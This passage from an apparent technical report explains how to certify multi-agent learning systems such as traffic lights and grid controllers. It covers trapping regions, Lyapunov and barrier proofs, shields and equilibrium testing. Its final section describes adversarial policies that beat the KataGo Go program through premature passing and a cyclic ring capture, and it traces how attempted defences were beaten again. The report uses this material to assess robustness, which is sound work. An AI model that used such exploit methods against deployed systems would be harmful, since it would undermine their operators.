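Take r = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, for which L = 0.5 is a safe bound. The right face is a line 0.4 long. The push at its centre is 0.032, but step 2 requires more than 0.1, so the algorithm cuts the line in half. Both halves also fail, so it cuts them again. Each of the four quarters needs a push above 0.025. Three pass, with 0.027, 0.037 and 0.047, but the one next to the weak corner has only 0.017, so the algorithm cuts it in half. These two halves need more than 0.0125 and pass with 0.0145 and 0.0195. The nine evaluations together prove the inequality for every point on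 the face.

The algorithm's results for this game are below, next to the exact push at the weakest corner.

| r | ε | Weakest inward push, 4r³ − εr | Algorithm's result | Reported limit on γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | Trapping region | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | Trapping region | 7.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Trapping region | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | Trapping region | 10⁻¹⁷ |
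| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.001 | Rejected | – |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.022 | Trapping region | 1.9 × 10⁻² |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.012 | Trapping region | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | Trapping region | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.008 | Rejected | – |

The results match the formula except at r = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, which lies exactly on the limit. The push at the corner is zero there, so the square is not a trapping region. In exact arithmetic the algorithm would halve the piece next to the corner forever, because the corner is never the centre of a piece. The computer accepted the square, almost certainly because of rounding, as the step-size limit of 10⁻¹⁷ suggests. An assessor should treat such a tiny step-size limit as a failure and ask for software that controls its rounding errors.

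The other limits are safe but stricter than necessary. For r = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the exact values m = 0.012 and M = 0.052 allow any γ below 0.46, a limit about a thousand times the reported figure. The reported limit is probably so low because the algorithm uses rough bounds on the push.

### Sampling four traffic lights in a simulator

When the rewards come from a traffic simulator, F has no known formula. For such cases, Czechowski and Oliehoek offer a second algorithm, which evaluates F on a grid of points on each face of the box and accepts the box if F points inwards at all of them.

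They tried it on the four traffic lights in SUMO, an open-source simulator that models individual vehicles. The junctions are 200 metres apart, and no vehicle turns left or right. A car enters each outer lane every ten seconds, or every five on the route through the two northern junctions. Each light estimates its slope from a pair of two-hour episodes with settings 0.1 seconds apart. The safe set gives every road at least 20 seconds of green, so all four settings must stay between 20 and 40 seconds.

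On each face, one light sits at a limit and the other three each take five values, which makes 125 samples per face and 1,000 in all. F pointed inwards at every one. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors. Simulating 500 learning steps took about eight hours, because each step depends on the one before, so a run can use only one processor. Runs that started on the boundary stayed inside the set.

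The paper concludes that learning can never leave the set, but without a known Lipschitz constant L, the samples support this conclusion without proving it. Under the paper's theorem, the samples prove the claim if L is below m*/D, where m* is the weakest push at any sample and D is the greatest distance from a point on a face to the nearest sample. If the five green-time values are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 seconds, D is about 4.3 seconds, so the push must change by less than m*/4.3 for each second of green time. The paper gives neither L nor m* for the traffic network. The limit on the step size also depends on L, so the paper has not shown that γ = 10⁻⁶ satisfies it.

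A Lipschitz constant may not exist. A car that just misses the green waits for much of another cycle, so a tiny change in green time can make the simulated waiting time jump. The supplier could smooth out these jumps by averaging over many random arrival patterns, but this would require more simulation.

The experiment also doesn't transfer directly to the model certificate. A box from 20 to 40 can be a trapping region when the smaller box from 24 to 36 is not, so the supplier would have to repeat the check. The busier route carries 12 cars per cycle, while the certificate allows 10.

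### How the cost grows

With five points per direction, a box with n parameters needs 2n × 5ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations, which is 1,000 for four parameters and about 39 million for ten. Ten lights would take more than two years on the same 32 processors, even if simulating ten took no longer than simulating four.

The paper's formula for the subdivision algorithm understates how fast the number of pieces can grow, because it raises only a logarithm of L/(2m) to the power n − 1. The logarithm counts how many times the algorithm halves each direction, and every halving doubles the number of pieces. Halving all three directions of a traffic-light face five times can produce 32³ = 32,768 pieces, while the formula implies 5³ = 125.

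Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest using the structure of the network as one way to reduce the number of samples. If ten lights form a ring and each light's waiting times depend only on its own setting and those of its two neighbours, each face needs 5² = 25 samples, and the box's 20 faces need 500 in total. The check would still be valid with weak effects from lights farther away if the supplier could bound those effects and subtract the bound from m.

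### Comparison with Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function also provides trapping regions. In the earlier two-agent example, V = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₂² falls by 15% at every update, so the points where V is at most some fixed number form an elliptical trapping region. No box around the equilibrium is a trapping region in that game, because agent 2's push, 2x₁ + x₂, is positive in the box's upper right corner, and learning can leave through the upper face. The subdivision algorithm would reject every box even though learning converges from every starting point, so a rejection does not show that learning is unsafe. The boundary argument extends to curved shapes, but both of the paper's algorithms handle only boxes.

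A Lyapunov function can bound the two circling agents even though they have no equilibrium that attracts learning, because ψ² + θ² falls at every update outside a small disc. Czechowski and Oliehoek argue that Lyapunov methods require such an equilibrium, which is true for proving convergence to zero but not for proving a bound. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the agents end up circling about 0.013 from zero, and a disc of radius 0.02 is a trapping region. A square needs a half-width of at least 0.158 to be one, so the Lyapunov bound is roughly eight times tighter here.

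The paper also argues that Lyapunov methods have to examine the whole region, not just its boundary. For the four lights, a grid through the whole box has 625 points with four slopes each, or 2,500 evaluations instead of the 1,000 needed for the boundary. The saving is larger on finer grids, but both numbers grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

Barrier certificates, such as those in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), bound the physical state of a system under a fixed policy, whereas a trapping region bounds the policies themselves.

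### Noisy learners

The definition of a trapping region assumes that agents follow F exactly, but real traffic lights estimate their slopes from noisy data. If the error in a slope never exceeds some b < m, the same argument works with the stricter limit γ < (m − b)/(L(M + b)). If errors can be arbitrarily large, as with normally distributed noise, agents that learn at a constant rate will eventually leave any bounded region. The certificate then has to state a period and a probability, for example a 99% chance of staying inside the region for twelve months.

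*The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) identifies the sets of actions that noisy regularised learners keep to in games with finitely many actions. Each agent has a list of actions, and the lists are closed under better replies if every action off an agent's list earns it less than every action on it, as long as the other agents keep to their lists. The paper proves that the lists are stable if and only if they are closed in this sense. Stability here means that agents that start close enough to playing only listed actions will, with high probability, stay close and gradually abandon all other actions. The result also covers agents that see only their own rewards. The learning rate may stay constant, but these agents have to reduce their exploration over time.

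The condition is hard to meet when actions lie on a scale. For the range from 24 to 36 seconds, 36 would have to work better than 23. A light that works best at 26 seconds would probably not meet it, since 23 is much closer to 26 than 36 is.

An assessor should not rely on the printed proof yet, because Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, report a gap in the step that establishes convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points. They prove the corresponding result for continuous-time learning with constant noise.

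Cauvin and colleagues also show that, in any game, noise brings every such learner arbitrarily close to playing a single action in finite time, though it may later move on to another. They show that in harmonic games, a class that includes matching pennies, learning leaves any closed region of fully mixed policies in finite expected time, however weak the noise. A certificate for these learners can therefore guarantee which actions remain in use, but not that the agents will keep mixing them in roughly the same proportions.

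*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) studies a single noisy Q-learner whose scores are a weighted sum of features. It proves that the weights approach a bounded set and gives a rate, although researchers had widely believed that such learners could diverge. However, the proof determines the size of that set, and nothing guarantees that all the weights in it produce safe policies.

### Larger learners

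Sampling the faces of a box is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value training could reach, for instance if someone had tampered with part of the data. Each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. But the method treats the parameters as independent, which makes the intervals too wide. According to *MIBP-Cert* (2024), the excess accumulates from step to step and can make the bounds explode even when training has reached a minimum. MIBP-Cert's exact calculation gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

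Another approach is to keep learning inside a safe region. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region of network parameters in which a model provably meets a requirement. They move any update that would leave this region back into it, so the guarantee holds regardless of the new data or the learning algorithm.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. An engineer marks the unsafe actions in each state. The method then computes a box around the current parameters in which every policy prefers a safe action in all the marked states, and clips each later update to keep the parameters inside that box. In two small grid worlds, the agent learned new tasks and stayed safe on the original one, while a method that only penalised large changes could lose the safe behaviour.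 The guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action, so it does not cover random exploration.

Both papers deal with one learner, but clipping would work for several. If every supplier clips its own agent's parameters to a box, the joint policy stays in the combined box, and nobody has to know the learning rules. The assessor would still have to check the whole combined box for joint harms such as gridlock. For the traffic lights, a line of code can clip each setting to between 24 and 36 seconds, which supports the certificate's line on learning better than any number of samples. A trapping region still adds some protection, because settings inside it stay within the limits even if a faulty software update removes the clip. Without a trapping region, settings that learning had been pushing against the clip would drift out.

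## Certifying how the trained agents behave in operation

A clip or a trapping region can keep the green times of the four traffic lights between 24 and 36 seconds, but this does not prove that the queues stay short. To prove that they do, the supplier has to analyse the physical system under fixed policies, or under every policy in the permitted range. The state is now the length of each queue or, in a power grid, the voltage and frequency at each connection point.

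Engineers mostly use two kinds of proof to certify how trained agents behave in operation. A Lyapunov function shows that the system returns to a physical equilibrium after a disturbance, and a barrier certificate shows that it never enters an unsafe state.

### What each kind of proof covers

The generators in a power grid turn in step with its frequency, which is 50 or 60 hertz. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency drops. In a much simplified model with one generator, let ω be the deviation from the target frequency and θ the generator's angle from its resting position. In scaled units, θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −θ − ω. The term −θ pulls the generator back like a spring, and −ω slows it like friction.

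A Lyapunov proof for this system takes three steps:

1. Choose a quantity that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, here V = ½θ² + ½ω².
2. Calculate how V changes as the system moves. The rate is θω + ω(−θ − ω) = −ω², so V never rises.
3. Show that V cannot stop falling too early. It pauses whenever ω = 0, but unless θ is also zero, ω immediately starts to change again.

The system therefore returns to rest from any starting point. This rules out lasting harms, such as a frequency that drifts away or oscillates forever, but not brief ones. If θ starts at 1 and ω at 0, the frequency dips to −0.55 before it recovers. Protective relays set to cut off customers at −0.5 would then do so even though the grid is stable.

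A barrier certificate deals with such limits. It is a function h of the state, and C is the set of states where h is zero or positive. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state lies in C.
2. No unsafe state lies in C.
3. A system that starts in C never leaves it.

For the generator, h = ½ − V meets the last condition because V never rises. C is then a disc of radius 1, so from the starting state above, the frequency never falls below −1. This proves safety if the relays trip at −1.1. If they trip at −0.8, the disc contains unsafe states and the certificate fails, even though the frequency actually falls only to −0.55. The engineer would then have to find an h that fits the motion more closely. A barrier certificate also doesn't prove recovery, since a frequency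 that stayed at −0.9 forever would satisfy it.

A single Lyapunov function for many agents takes all their states as inputs, which makes it hard to find and to check. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, instead give each agent i its own function Vᵢ, which depends only on that agent's state. Neighbours may slow the decrease of Vᵢ, within limits. With two agents, for example, V₁ might change at a rate of at most −2V₁ + V₂, and V₂ at a rate of at most V₁ − 2V₂. The matrix of these coefficients has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so both functions shrink to zero. If each neighbour's coefficient were 3 instead of 1, one eigenvalue would be +1 and the certificate would fail.

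Each agent also has its own barrier function. The condition on this function prevents the agent from crossing the edge of its safe set while the others are inside theirs. Zhou and Yang's team trains the controllers and certificates as neural networks, has a verifier search for violations, and retrains on any it finds. They tested the method on simulated robot teams and columns of vehicles.

### Grid controllers that are stable for any weights

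Checking a neural network after training takes a lot of computation, and the supplier has to repeat the check whenever the weights change. In power grids, engineers can often avoid this by using a network whose form guarantees monotonicity, so that every choice of weights gives a stable system. For a single controller, monotonicity means that its output only moves in one direction as its input rises.

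*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to frequency regulation. Each generator keeps an internal number s and supplies extra power u = f(s), where f is a small neural network. s falls when the frequency is too high or extra power is expensive. It also responds to a signal about the local power balance, which neighbouring controllers calculate together. Each f must be strictly increasing, pass through zero and have a limited slope. The network's construction makes f strictly increasing whatever it learns.

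For each generator, the Lyapunov function in the proof includes the area between the curve f and its resting value. This area is positive on both sides of the resting point only if f is increasing, so this step of the proof needs monotonicity. The function then falls because the grid has natural damping and because each extra unit of power costs more than the last. Neither depends on the exact shape of f. In the model, the frequency therefore returns to its target from any starting point, and the generators share the extra load at the lowest total cost.

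Yu and colleagues trained the networks on random changes in demand in a standard model of the New England grid, with 39 connection points and ten generators. They then applied one large disturbance at five points at once and compared the result with a linear controller:

| | Learned controller | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence time (seconds) | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Largest frequency deviation | 0.168 | 0.180 |
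| Control cost during recovery | 123.3 | 133.8 |

The theorem covers only the return to the target. The smaller dip is a test result for one disturbance, so a certificate about relay limits would still need a barrier proof. The paper also describes the convergence as "potentially exponential" if a time-weighted total of the frequency deviations stays finite over an infinite run. Training cannot show that this condition holds, because it simulates only finite runs, in which the total is always finite.

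Two assumptions limit the stability result. The model treats the power flow on each line as proportional to the difference in angle between its ends, which is accurate only for small differences. The proof also assumes that f can reach any output, which the stated conditions don't guarantee. A real generator has a maximum output, and if a disturbance requires more than that, the grid has no equilibrium to return to.

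### Voltage control and the limits of the guarantee

Voltage control has a similar theory. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can supply reactive power, which raises the voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the inverters move their reactive power q towards a learned target φ(v) that depends on the voltages v:

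q(t+1) = q(t) + ε(φ(v(t)) − q(t)).

The grid responds with v = Xq + v̂, where the matrix X describes the power lines and v̂ collects all other influences. The condition for stability is that for any two sets of voltages v and v′,

(φ(v) − φ(v′)) · (v − v′) ≤ 0.

This is the inequality that defines a monotone game, with voltages in place of policies. It requires the controllers' combined response to oppose any change in voltage.

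The proof follows D, the squared distance of the voltages from equilibrium, weighted by the inverse of X. After one step D is the sum of three terms. One is (1 − ε)²D, because the inverters move only part of the way. Another is a product of the changes in φ and v, which the condition keeps at zero or below. The last comes from overreaction and is at most ε²L²‖X‖²D, where L is the steepest slope of φ. D therefore falls at every step if ε is less than 1 and

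ε < 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²).

For a single inverter with X = 1 and a target that falls by 3 for each unit of voltage, the formula requires ε < 0.2. Each step multiplies the voltage error by 1 − 4ε, so the error actually shrinks whenever ε < 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and the voltage swings more widely with each step until the inverter reaches its limit.

The example also qualifies the claim that stability holds for any weights. The limit on ε depends on L, which depends on the weights, so the supplier has to bound the slope after training or build a cap into the network. Yuan and colleagues also suggest reducing ε in operation until the controllers work well, which is sensible engineering but could not support a certificate.

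Earlier designs required each inverter to lower its reactive power when its own voltage rose. Yuan and colleagues require this only of the group as a whole, so one inverter may respond the wrong way if others compensate. They train one network for each group of inverters that can communicate, restrict it to convex functions, and use the function's negated slopes as targets. Because the function is convex, these targets always meet the group requirement.

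However, the implementation clips each target to the range its inverter can deliver. The paper's analysis omits this clipping, which can break the condition. Suppose that when two voltages both rise by 1, inverter 1 raises its target by 1 and inverter 2 lowers its target by 3. Together they push the voltages down. Once inverter 2 reaches its limit, only inverter 1 still responds, and it pushes the voltages up. This cannot happen when each inverter reads only its own voltage and lowers its target as that voltage rises, because clipping a decreasing function never makes it increase.

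This simpler, decentralised design also suits a grid with several owners. The grid operator can publish a maximum slope and one value of ε for all inverters, chosen to satisfy the formula at that slope, and each owner can show that its own inverter complies. The inverters can also keep learning, because with ε fixed, D shrinks by at least the same factor per step for every falling curve that respects the slope limit. A nightly update therefore moves the resting voltage but cannot start a growing oscillation, provided the voltages have time to settle between updates.

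Yuan and colleagues tested their controllers on a model of the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 connection points and 13 controlled solar generators. The networks learned by imitating optimal settings calculated in advance, rather than from reward. Controllers with more communication performed better. The tests used the full nonlinear equations, for which the theorem guarantees a return to equilibrium only if the system starts close enough to it, without specifying how close. The method also does not ensure that the voltage settles within its legal limits, so an assessor needs separate evidence that it does.

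### Safety proofs for systems with thousands of states

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses "monotone" to describe the physical system instead of the controller. A system is monotone if a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. A road network is monotone if adding cars to any queue never shortens a queue in a later cycle.

This property makes safety much easier to check, provided that adding to an unsafe state always leaves it unsafe, as it does with overlong queues. Suppose a network has eight queues, each with a limit of 30 cars. The supplier starts a simulation with 30 cars in every queue, adds the largest possible number of arrivals and runs one cycle. If no queue ends above 30, none can from any of the about 850 billion other combinations of queue lengths within the limit, and the same holds in every later cycle.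 When a single box of states is too crude, Alavi and colleagues divide the state space into cells and learn a monotone barrier certificate, which they check at selected points of each cell.

They prove that if such a system is safe, a monotone certificate exists. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to find one, but if it finishes, the certificate is formally valid for the simulated system. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 states and, in their largest example, a network of oscillators with 13,659 states.

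Learned policies can destroy monotonicity. Suppose a traffic light gives north–south traffic a longer green when more north–south cars arrive. The light then holds back east–west cars, which shortens the east–west queue at the next junction. Adding cars has shortened a queue, so the network is no longer monotone. Lights that keep the same division of green time all day, as in Czechowski and Oliehoek's experiment, avoid this problem. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the resulting bounds may be too wide to prove safety.

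### The motorway trial in Tennessee

Outside simulation, learned traffic control has relied on safeguards and measurement. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium of universities, car makers and public agencies sent 100 cars with experimental cruise control into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. Kathy Jang, Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues described the learned controllers in 2024.

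The policy used the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The researchers trained it by single-agent reinforcement learning in a simulator built from recorded driving on the same motorway. The cars did not keep learning on the road, so the trial tested how fixed policies interact, not how agents learn together.

A human driver sat in every car and could take over. The learned policy worked through the car's existing cruise control, and limits on the gap kept it from following the car ahead too closely or falling too far behind. Cameras along the motorway tracked the surrounding traffic, and the team estimated fuel use from the recorded speeds. They reported a trend towards 15 to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, but said the exact effect was hard to measure.

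The trial did not prove that the cars would damp every wave or never cause a collision, and a week of driving could not have shown this statistically. If each car had covered 200 miles a day for five days without a crash, the combined 100,000 miles would support, with 95% confidence, a claim of less than one crash per 33,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles.

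### Learning only where safety can last

A state can be acceptable now and still lead inevitably to harm. A robot that moves three cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. With only five free cells ahead, it will crash even if it starts braking immediately. Two such robots approaching each other need 12 cells between them if both brake, and no distance is enough if one of them never brakes. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the joint policy.

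Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, give every agent two policies, one for staying safe and one for the task. Let h(x) be negative exactly when state x breaks a safety rule. The safety value of a state is

V(x) = γ × min{h(x), V(next state)},

where γ is a number below 1 and the safety policies determine the next state. V is negative if those policies will ever break the rule from x, and otherwise zero. The states with value zero form a controlled invariant set, from which the agents can stay safe forever.

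The agents improve their safety policies one at a time until none can raise the safety value alone. The result is a Nash equilibrium for safety, but the method may miss some safe states. For example, suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a wall. They are safe if both stop, but if only one stops, they drop the beam. If a dropped beam counts as at least as bad as a collision, neither robot gains by stopping alone, so the method can wrongly classify failure as unavoidable. This kind of error makes the method too cautious, but it does not add unsafe states to the set of states it classifies as safe.

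Within the set, agents may choose only actions that keep the group there. They take turns improving their task policies for a shared reward and converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the reward by changing its policy alone without breaking the shared safety rule. The equilibrium is called "generalised" because each agent's permitted actions depend on what the others do.

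The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, deterministic transitions, a shared reward and agents that all observe the full state, so it does not cover traffic with random arrivals. For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the tables with neural networks. In experiments on standard benchmarks, this version earned more reward with fewer violations than earlier methods, but the proof does not extend to it. The formula also makes approximation harder, because every safe state has a value of exactly zero and an arbitrarily small error can misclassify a state.

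### Shields based on contracts

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before an agent can take them. One central shield can examine the joint action, but if each agent has its own shield, the shields need to be coordinated. At the one-lane bridge, one delivery robot can enter safely only if the other waits. If each robot's shield permitted only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots would wait forever.

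*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract gives each agent a promise, written in temporal logic, and together the promises must imply the safety rule for the whole group. If robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter. If both can read a shared clock, robot 1 could promise to enter only in odd rounds and robot 2 only in even ones.

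Each robot's safety now depends on the other's promise, so Adalat and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by certifying all the promises together. They combine a finite model of the environment with a monitor for each promise, and compute which actions each shield can permit so that no combination of permitted actions ever leads to a broken promise. Safety then follows by induction, because if every promise has held so far, the shields ensure that all of them hold in the next step.

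During training, the agents try several contracts from a list and learn which one brings the most reward. This exploration is safe because every contract on the list already has a safety proof. The agents can learn the best safe behaviour only if some contract on the list permits it.

The resulting proof holds for any learned policy as long as the shields stay on. It requires cooperative agents and a finite model that captures every safety-relevant detail of the environment. The paper evaluates the method in six environments. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete problems. An assessor should also ask how the agents agree on which contract is in force. If robot 1 follows a contract under which robot 2 waits, while robot 2 follows one under which robot 1 waits, both will enter the bridge.

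### Sampling the memory of a policy

Many agents see only part of the state and use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Given the same current sensor readings, such an agent may brake for an obstacle after one history and drive into it after another. A verifier therefore has to consider every memory the agent could have. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) shows that calculating the exact share of memories that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, and therefore infeasible for networks of realistic size. Methods that bound each memory value separately are faster, but they include memories that no real history could produce, which raises false alarms.

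Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share instead:

1. Run the trained policy and record the memories that occur.
2. Train a classifier to recognise memories that could occur in a given situation.
3. Sample memories that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to the undesired action.
4. Use statistical bounds to choose enough samples for the required error and confidence.

Under a standard bound for such samples, estimating the share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples. This precision is too coarse for a limit of one in 1,000, because the true share could be as high as 1% even if the estimate is zero.

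The share also measures a volume of possible memories, not how often the agent fails in operation, and the agent may spend most of its time in a small part of that volume. In the paper's formal definition, the denominator includes memories that cannot occur. If only 1% of all memories could occur and every one of those led to a collision, the reported share would be 1%. An assessor should ask for the share among memories that can occur, weighted by how often each one does.

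For a group of agents, Marzari and Marchesini report the failure rate of the worst agent. If four agents each fail 1% of the time, independently, the reported rate is 1%, but at least one agent fails 3.9% of the time. Adding the four rates gives a safe upper limit of 4%. The method checks each agent's behaviour separately, so it cannot detect a joint harm such as gridlock, in which no single agent does anything wrong. Its result is an estimate from samples, not a proof. Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on single-agent and cooperative multi-agent tasks.

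### Learned certificates without verification

When engineers cannot write down a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate by hand, they train a neural network to act as one. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so the network may violate them elsewhere. As Marzari and colleagues put it, such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

Ren and colleagues provide a check for certificates built from ReLU networks. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. The check examines each region that the boundary h = 0 crosses and tests whether the system's motion ever lowers h at the boundary. It can prove a certificate wrong as well as confirm it, whereas a failed check under most earlier methods could mean either a bad certificate or an overly strict test. The method requires the system's equations, and the number of regions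 can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Some published methods are described as offering guarantees but lack such a check. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier method for large groups of agents, based on neural graph control barrier functions, lacks formal verification. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) describes a Lyapunov-based "stability constraint" for a single inverter, which is a penalty in the reward that grows when a measure of the system's energy rises. The penalty discourages instability during training, but the agent can still accept it in exchange for a higher reward elsewhere, so the penalty alone does not prove that the trained policy is stable.

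A clearer case is *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021). Three agents collect flags in a building with security cameras, a problem with about 820 million states. The method builds a smaller abstract model and uses a model checker to find joint plans that meet safety limits, such as a probability below 15% that all three agents are caught. During training, a shield blocks every action that departs from the chosen plan and gives the agent a penalty of 1.

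The paper promises formal guarantees in both training and testing, but it also states that "the shield will no longer be needed at test time" because the agents learn from the penalties. The model checker verified the plan, and the shield forced the agents to follow it. Without the shield, the guarantee depends on neural networks having learned never to choose a blocked action, which the penalties encourage but do not ensure. If a trained agent chose a blocked action in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, about 18% of episodes with 200 decisions would include at least one departure from the verified plan. Leaving the shield on in operation would prevent such departures.

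## Testing whether trained agents are at an equilibrium

Most agents that a supplier will want to certify are deep neural networks, which rarely meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. An assessor therefore has to test whether the agents are at a stable equilibrium rather than assume it.

Checking whether trained agents are at a stable Nash equilibrium takes two tests, because agents can be at a Nash equilibrium that is unstable, or at a stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium. An exploitability test checks whether any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. A stability test checks whether the joint policy stays in place while learning continues.

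### Training a best responder

Exploitability is the amount that agents could gain by switching to a best response, the policy that earns an agent the most against the others' present policies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. An assessor can estimate it as follows:

1. Save the trained joint policy and freeze every agent except one.
2. Measure what that agent's trained policy earns against the frozen others.
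3. Train a new policy for the same agent, with the same reward, to do as well as possible against them.
4. Measure the new policy's gain in fresh episodes, since the highest of many noisy training results overstates it.
5. Repeat for every agent, with different algorithms, starting points and training budgets.

If the largest gain found for any of the four traffic lights is 300 vehicle-seconds, the lights are not at an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 300. But the true exploitability may be much higher, because training may have missed a better policy.

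In rock–paper–scissors, a poorly trained best responder can make an exploitable agent appear to be at equilibrium. For example, a frozen agent might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, then against this agent scissors averages −0.25, rock 0 and paper +0.25. A tester whose best responder has only learned to play rock measures no gain and might conclude that the agent is at equilibrium, but its true exploitability is 0.25, which a responder gets by always playing paper. The gain of any trained responder is a lower bound on exploitability, and confirming the exact value requires checking all three actions.

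Such a complete check is sometimes possible. If each traffic light must use a whole number of seconds from 24 to 36, a supplier can change one light at a time and simulate all 49 joint settings. Apart from simulation noise, this gives the most any light could gain by switching to another fixed setting. A light that adjusted its green time to the traffic might still gain more, so the supplier should state which policies the result covers.

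When the other agents are frozen, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the problem has few enough states, dynamic programming solves it exactly. For a larger problem, a supplier can prove an upper bound without finding the best response. This requires a function U of the state that is never negative at the end of an episode and satisfies

U(state) ≥ reward + expected U(next state)

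for every state and action. No policy can then earn more than U from any state. As with a barrier certificate, the difficulty is checking the condition everywhere. The game of Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so testers there have only lower bounds.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a two-player zero-sum board game in which players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of search steps is called its "visits". If KataGo played a Nash equilibrium strategy, it would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, provided both sides played black equally often.

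In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo without search. As it began to win, the researchers matched it against stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

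The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

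An assessor who stopped there would have missed a second attacker, which the researchers obtained by training against the patched version. This attacker instead gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. The "cyclic" attack won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

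The attacker itself loses to amateur Go players. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without access to KataGo's network. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, equilibrium play earns 0.5, so a 97% win rate against KataGo puts its exploitability at 0.47 or more out of a possible 0.5. Self-play results could not have revealed this, because any program, however weak, wins half its games against a copy of itself. KataGo's strength against people was no better evidence of equilibrium, because its human opponents had apparently never tried the ring.

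### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

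Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The first alternated defence and attack for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second was a new program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network instead combines information from small local patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this caused the weakness.

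The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

| Version attacked | Defence | Attacker's win rate | Visits used by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on positions from the attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
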